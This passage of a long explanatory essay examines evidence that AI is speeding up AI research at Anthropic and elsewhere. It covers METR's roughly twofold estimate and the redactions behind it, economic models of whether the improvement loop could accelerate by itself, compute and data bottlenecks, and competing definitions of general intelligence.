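Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have understated their ability, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it said it would not be surprised by a true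 figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Another possibility is that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. This would matter a great deal for future progress, because such a jump might not happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but argues that the internal models rule it out. He says that adding the most recent internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

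An acceleration in progress may have causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A new way of training can apparently speed up progress for a while without AI helping with the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7. The same calculation with the figure for all developers gives about 1.3.

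Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

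Mowshowitz thinks the redactions mean METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR saw the evidence and still settled on about twice the old rate. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Some of it could have pointed to less acceleration. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions, which is a reason to take the criticism it did make seriously.

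### Whether Anthropic had already doubled its speed in August

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

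The private version of the same risk report was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

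The measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than 2x. A doubling may therefore be less modest than it sounds next to claims of 8x or 12x. The argument follows the earlier steps in reverse.

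Models improve because of better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute grows as before, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds of the total, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

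Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the elasticity of research progress with respect to each is about a half, making research two to three times faster with the same experimental compute takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the supply of human researchers is growing no faster than it used to. Cotra thinks that after some months of this, every researcher may need to do everything about ten times faster to sustain that pace, which is close to the speed-up the staff report. Working ten times faster helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people on one problem get in each other's way.

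This argument's weakness is that it squares any error in the starting number. If methods and compute used to contribute equally, and progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, then methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour has to speed up by a factor of about three. Starting from METR's lowest figure, 1.1, gives a labour speedup of 1.4, while starting from its highest, 2.9, gives 23. The staff's 12x is in the middle of this range, but the range is so wide that most other estimates would also have fallen within it.

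The count of code is a partial check. With the same elasticities, a gain of 2.8 times in research per researcher makes methods improve about 1.7 times as fast and models about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. The figure for models is close to the 1.4 METR found with all developers' models and well short of 1.9. If 1.9 is right, AI must be helping researchers with much more than code, or its help must have grown a lot between the spring and October, or something other than AI must have contributed. The first two explanations are quite plausible, but the comparison still suggests that a speed-up of somewhat less than two would fit the public evidence at least as well as two does.

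### What researchers still have to decide

AI assistance could keep growing without ever replacing researchers, and how far it can go depends on the work that people still do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Carrying out experiments is no longer the difficult part. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52x faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

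In that test, Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method in advance. In another experiment, Claude agents had to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

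Anthropic's test of research judgment is closer to the work people still do. In real working sessions from January to March 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour, for example while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It gave Claude models the session up to that point and asked each one what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was winning 64 percent.

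Anthropic says it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which favors the model, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher had chosen well and measure how often the model would have chosen worse. A judge from the same family of models may also prefer the kind of step that Claude tends to suggest. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

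AI has done worse on other tests of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own work, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

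In reply to the objection that choosing problems matters most, Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal with mediocre judgment while people supplied the direction, though they would have more and more to direct. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already has Claude check every proposed change. Based on past incidents on its chat service, it estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, which is enough to help human reviewers but far from enough to replace them.

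### Forecasts of automated research

Recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of this kind of progress. In 2025, METR introduced a pilot study in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by writing that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on hard, months-long projects "in under a decade". According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

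In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. By March, Cotra considered the forecast too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours only one month into the year, and that a horizon of more than 100 hours by December now seemed likely. METR had few tasks long enough to measure such horizons precisely, so the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

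METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

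Cotra suggests that long horizons might soon stop mattering, because people usually split a year of software work into pieces of a few weeks at most. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could in principle keep a project of any size moving, with some copies planning and others carrying out the plans. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without knowledge of the whole might take two months of skilled work. Such planning also depends on judgment, and AI systems showed weak judgment in METR's November tests.

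The most aggressive forecasts extend the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next twelve months.

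Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but says it could if good research judgment doesn't come from more compute and data, or if the supply of chips and electricity falls behind. Todd's date is especially vulnerable to the first possibility. A curve for the share of research that AI can do mostly reflects work it has already learned, and extending the curve to 100 percent assumes that AI will learn the rest at the same pace. The time-horizon forecasts failed because models improved faster than expected at tasks with a clear measure of success. Choosing which experiments deserve the compute has no such measure, so a forecaster could overestimate progress there even after underestimating it on measurable tasks.

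## When the improvement loop would keep accelerating by itself

AI could speed up AI research for years without the feedback ever becoming strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. Under the stricter test that Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, progress would have to keep speeding up even if the supply of researchers, chips and every other outside input stopped growing. In September 2026 they concluded that the feedback was probably still too weak for this, though it was getting stronger. Their conclusion depends on three numbers, one of which nobody has measured.

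### The Jones equation

The calculation starts from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. The improvement in *A* each year is then proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^φ.

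Both exponents are elasticities. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 0, a fixed staff adds the same amount to *A* every year, however good the algorithms already are. That amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so the growth rate falls. The growth rate stays constant only if a 1 percent rise in *A* also raises the yearly improvement by 1 percent, which means φ equals 1. If φ is above 1, each 1 percent gain in *A* makes the next one easier, so the growth rate keeps rising even with a fixed staff.

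Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research. If AI research follows the same pattern, human researchers alone will not produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Adding AI to the equation

The next step is to let AI do some of the research. Better algorithms make a more capable model, and a more capable model finds more improvements to the algorithms. A rise in *A* now affects later progress by two routes, the direct one in Jones's formula and a new one through the model. The elasticities along the new route multiply, and the two routes add up:

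combined elasticity = φ + (response of capability to algorithms × response of discoveries to capability).

Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. Suppose φ is 0.4, 1 percent better algorithms make the model 1 percent more capable, and a 1 percent more capable model yields 0.5 percent more discoveries. The total is 0.9, and progress fades once outside inputs stop growing. If later models are more useful in research and the 0.5 rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up, though the company might not notice anything unusual on the day the total passes 1.

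With a constant combined elasticity *E*, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes eight months, the pace Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

| Combined elasticity | 1st doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling | Time for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
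| 0.8 (fading) | 8 months | 10.6 months | 28 months | 9 years | 67 years |
| 1 (steady) | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 13 years |
| 1.2 (accelerating) | 8 months | 6.1 months | 2.3 months | 17 days | 4.8 years |

Twenty doublings multiply efficiency by about a million, so even the fading loop produces very large gains given enough time. In the bottom row, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 5.2 years. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, is this kind of growth without bound in finite time. No real quantity can grow that way, so the elasticity must fall at some point, and the acceleration could end after two doublings or after twenty.

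The rows are hard to tell apart at the start. At the third doubling, nearly a year and a half in, the fading and accelerating loops differ by only a few months, which is much less than the uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

### Fifteen percent per point

To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort. The strength of the loop is then the product of three terms:

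- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

For the first term, they assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. They assume research effort has also tripled each year, because both staff and experimental chips grew at roughly that rate. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a return to research of 1. To keep its percentage rate of progress, a company must therefore increase its research effort as fast as its algorithms improve.

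The third term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 was associated with a gain of 6.5 points. If better algorithms work like extra compute, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 17 percent more efficient. With a return to research of 1, research effort must also rise by 17 percent to keep up the pace, and the loop sustains itself if the better model supplies at least that much extra effort. In the paper's logarithmic terms, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per index point.

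Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made the company's research 15 percent more productive. Nobody has published that measurement, so the paper instead uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI did not clearly help engineers, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point. AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12 to meet the condition over the same 16 points.

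The true figure could well be lower than 9 percent, even if the self-reported gains are accurate. Labour is only one part of research effort. If labour and compute count equally, the fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the return drops to a little over 4 percent a point. The comparison also mixes models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points end at Opus 4.8. The 12x that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by the autumn does not show that the company has reached the threshold, because with equal shares it amounts to about 3.5x in research effort, and the models had moved further up the index by then.

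But the average over 16 points can be low even if the return rises steeply at the end. Suppose AI raised researchers' productivity to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times that original level over the last six. The average would still be 9 percent, but the return on the last six points would be about 16 percent, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

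### How much the inputs could change the answer

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The calibration uses the 3x yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. A later estimate for the entire training process, including post-training, is 3.5x a year, and Ho has since put it at 10x. The computer scientist Hans Gundlach and colleagues found lower rates of about 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x for the largest. The table shows how the threshold would change under each estimate if the rest of the calibration stayed the same.

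| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Research effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 | 42% | about 790x |
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% | 19x |
| 3x | 1.00 | 15% | 12x |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 13% | 9x |
| 10x | 2.10 | 7% | 3.2x |

If the reported 4x measured research effort, it would already exceed the threshold under the highest estimate but fall far short under the lowest. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably know which estimate applies to them, but outsiders have poor data on the compute used for any model since 2024.

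The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be small or large. If these agents are making research effort grow much faster than threefold, and algorithms are not improving that fast, the return to research is lower than 1.

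A second way to estimate the missing middle term is to treat a company's AI workforce as a number of copies multiplied by a quality factor. The response of research effort to capability is then the value of better quality relative to more copies, times the share of research spending that goes on running the copies. In data from 2023, the relative value of quality is 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the company would reach the threshold only when it spent about half its research budget on running AI researchers, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Agents could not yet do much research in 2023, so the estimate is a reason for doubt but little more.

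Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call its calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR. They add that none of the reasons for expecting an acceleration to fizzle out has overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Why a measured speed-up is not enough

Whether the loop would keep accelerating by itself depends on what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before isn't direct evidence on this, because those inputs are still growing very fast. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from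 2023 to 2025. Progress could keep speeding up while companies added more of these inputs, even if the loop were well below the threshold for accelerating by itself.

Even an acceleration that AI caused entirely might be temporary. In the simplest version of the Jones equation, where λ is 1 and φ is 0, algorithmic efficiency triples every year if research effort does. If a new coding agent doubled everyone's research effort overnight, and effort then went back to tripling each year, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would double at once. It would be only 20 percent above its old level after one year and 6 percent after two, because the faster pace would have used up easy ideas sooner. Someone who measured progress just after the agent arrived would correctly find that AI had doubled the growth rate, but the rate would already have stopped rising.

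Real AI systems keep getting better, so the company would get another such boost with each new model. The boosts would add up to a lasting acceleration only if they were large enough, which depends on how much research effort each index point adds.

No company is likely to hold its staff and chips constant for two years to find out, but there are cheaper ways to learn more. The paper's list of useful data from AI companies includes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI agents, and the share of technical advances that comes from AI. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

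### The case for an explosion on existing hardware

The best-developed argument that the loop will pass the threshold is in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start at the point where AI can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing the results, which is later than where the calibration starts. They argue that soon after that point, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, which alone would make progress much faster.

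The loop would keep accelerating if each improvement in AI software speeds up research more than diminishing returns slow it down. Eth and Davidson compare how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the number of human researchers has grown, and find that software has probably improved faster. Suppose software gets twice as good whenever the research workforce grows by 80 percent. Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. That is more than the 80 percent increase needed to double the software again at the same pace, so the next doubling comes sooner. On this view, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, with no new hardware.

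The argument is consistent with the finding that today's feedback is too weak. People remain a bottleneck when AI does only part of the research. Full automation removes that bottleneck, so the loop could be at half strength one year and past the threshold soon afterwards. A better algorithm can also have two benefits, making a model more capable and reducing the compute needed to run each copy. Cunningham and colleagues show that the second benefit can push the total over the threshold when the first is not enough.

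The weak point is that Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of researchers. Over the same years, companies also gave each researcher far more compute for experiments, so any progress that came from the extra compute is credited to the researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill correct for this, using figures in which research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Comparing efficiency with staff alone gives a return of 1.3, enough for an explosion. If compute is given two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third, the return to labour is about 0.3, which is far too low.

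### Whether compute for experiments would stop it

Fixed hardware limits how many models a company can train to test its ideas, so whether the improvement loop keeps accelerating depends on how much experimentation better reasoning can replace.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions for three cases, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that hardware stays fixed. Here φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8.

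- If labour can easily replace compute (an elasticity of substitution above 1), an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1. Here the sum is 1.2, so it happens.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With a share of one half the sum is 0.8, and growth fades.
- If labour is a poor replacement for compute (an elasticity below 1), an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1, and it fails.

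In the last case, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up effective research only to a fixed limit. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, that limit is twice the starting rate. If φ exceeded 1, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which is a good reason to doubt that φ is that high.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

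Their second estimate instead counts the near-full-size experiments a company can afford, because as the leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may need a larger model too. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

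Neither result deserves much weight. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the data can't be used to estimate how companies respond to such changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it but assumes that an experiment of fixed size stays equally useful as models grow, which few researchers would accept without qualification.

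Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. This is true of experiments that aim for a fixed level of ability, but it doesn't allow more full-size experiments, because a full-size model with better algorithms still uses the same number of chips. Learning more from small tests is a more promising way around this limit. If AI systems became better than human researchers at predicting how an idea will perform in a model a thousand times larger, they could make much more progress with the same hardware.

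Training time poses a similar problem. If every generation needs a three-month training run, progress can compound at most once every three months. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the efficiency gains to shorten the runs. A company whose algorithms become four times as efficient could train with four times the effective compute in three months, or with twice the effective compute in six weeks. The shorter runs would produce each new generation sooner, but with a smaller improvement.

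Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates research in which every test takes a fixed time and greater intelligence only means picking the most promising hypothesis more often. An AI that always picks well is then at most ten times as fast as one that picks well a tenth of the time. This limit follows almost directly from the assumptions, and a tenfold speedup is large, but it shows that better judgment can speed up research only so far. Once nearly all of a company's experiments are well chosen, a smarter AI has to need fewer experiments or shorter ones to speed up research further.

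### Gains that need bigger training runs

Small tests are a poor guide if the best ideas help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this has been true of many of the most important ideas. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that together these gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for the innovations they could not test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

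Most of the missing gain seemed to come from replacing the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350x. Including a better rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more text, along with the smaller improvements, brings the total to 3,360x. The transformer and the better rule, whose gains depend on the size of the training run, account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

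Gundlach and colleagues conclude that measured algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. If a company used the same algorithms every year while training with more and more compute, its models would become about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM of the same size, but would not improve compared with an ordinary transformer. A steady exponential trend in "algorithmic progress" may therefore partly reflect growth in compute, and it would stop if compute stopped growing.

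This would limit a loop running on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, better algorithms raise capability until their quality reaches 100. After that, even a perfect AI researcher can't raise it further without more chips.

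They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected large runs, and had no reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed supply of compute. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would look for different improvements. University laboratories already do this to some extent because they have few chips. The reply is plausible, but nobody knows how many such improvements are left to find.

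The evidence on scale is also less solid than the 88 percent suggests. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers for large scale and have put much less effort into LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for this kind of scale-dependent progress in historical data and found its contribution negligible. Controlled experiments are better evidence than a statistical fit to past models, because compute and algorithms improved together and their effects are hard to separate. However, the experiments stop at 2023 and leave out reasoning models, which by one estimate improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would.

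### Ideas and data running short

The oldest objection is that discoveries get harder to make. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that regularly doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad relies on this pattern in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than inputs such as computing power, and that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs far better evidence than its supporters have offered.

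Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, at least for an explosion without limit. But the fact that ideas get harder to find does not settle whether the loop would keep accelerating. In the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, better products contributed little to the research into still better products, so the figures mainly reflect φ. The loop through AI adds to φ, and the sum can exceed 1 even when φ is low. Whether it does depends on how much additional research a better model does, and the scale used to measure intelligence cancels out. Each extra point on the Epoch index takes a constant multiple of compute, which resembles the slow growth Thorstad describes, but that pattern alone does not show whether the condition is met.

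Recent evidence on whether the loop would keep accelerating by itself is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report a July 2026 METR experiment on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent of extra speed. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more. The agent seems to have made the easiest improvements and lacked the ideas to go further. This was a single run on code that many people had already worked on, so it is weak evidence about less-studied problems, but more spending on such agents would not by itself keep a loop going.

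Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Developers have learned to filter web text, and they spend heavily on worked examples and practice tasks. If better data produced much of the gain, the return to research is lower than it looks, because the calibration includes the improvement but not the spending on data. Cunningham and colleagues regard better filtering as a one-time boost, but they are more hopeful about data for post-training because AI can help make it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, which leaves room for other sources of progress. However, the best new dataset was reportedly ten times as efficient.

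### The slower loop through money

The analysis so far assumes fixed hardware, but better AI also earns money that can buy more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of feedback: advances in one field of research, such as software, help other fields, such as hardware, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

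A modest economic effect can decide whether progress accelerates. Suppose the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.7, so it would fade by itself. Suppose also that 1 percent better AI raises the developer's income by 0.2 percent, all of which goes into compute and data. If 1 percent more training compute and data together make the next model 1 percent better, this adds 0.2 to the total. The same money also buys more experiments and more AI researchers, which might add another 0.2. The total would then be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

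In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of the work in other sectors, produced growth without bound within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread fast enough. Even 5 percent may be hard to reach. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

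A single company doesn't have to wait for the whole economy, because it can spend its own revenue on chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, investors still fund most of these companies' spending, based on what they expect future models to earn. Spending can therefore grow faster than the technology improves, and the loop can stop if expectations fall while the models are still improving.

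The condition for acceleration also leaves out how long each cycle of the loop takes. A better algorithm can go into the next training run within weeks, but extra revenue has to be spent on chips and construction, which can proceed only as fast as factories and power supplies allow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for the loop in algorithms.

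## Whether better AI research leads to general intelligence

Premise 3 would remain uncertain even if a loop passed the threshold. Its models might become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient but stay mediocre at running a hospital or choosing between job applicants. Whether that would falsify the premise depends partly on how general intelligence is defined, since the same system can qualify under some current definitions but not others.

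### Definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any process a computer could simulate that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is a weighted sum of its rewards over all such environments:

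Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is the reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 more bits counts about a millionth as much. Nobody can calculate K in general, and its value depends on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this choice alone can give the same agent a very high or very low intelligence score.

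*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on a grid of generality and performance instead of giving them a single score. Generality runs from a single task to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is measured against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. To be rated general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most tasks.

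Premise 3 defines general intelligence economically, as AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. That cost includes any human time spent checking and repairing the output.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how much the choice of definition matters. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judged that it almost met his own definition, under which an AI has to match most experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he asked it to launch a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out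 whether Fable could run the business. He also asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second was a children's game with bells, and Fable noticed neither problem until he pointed it out.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | High reward across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | A score nobody can calculate, with no pass mark |
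| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | At least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Plausibly yes |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most computer tasks | Almost |
| Economic | People's cognitive work, across fields, at a competitive cost | No, because people still have to repair much of it |

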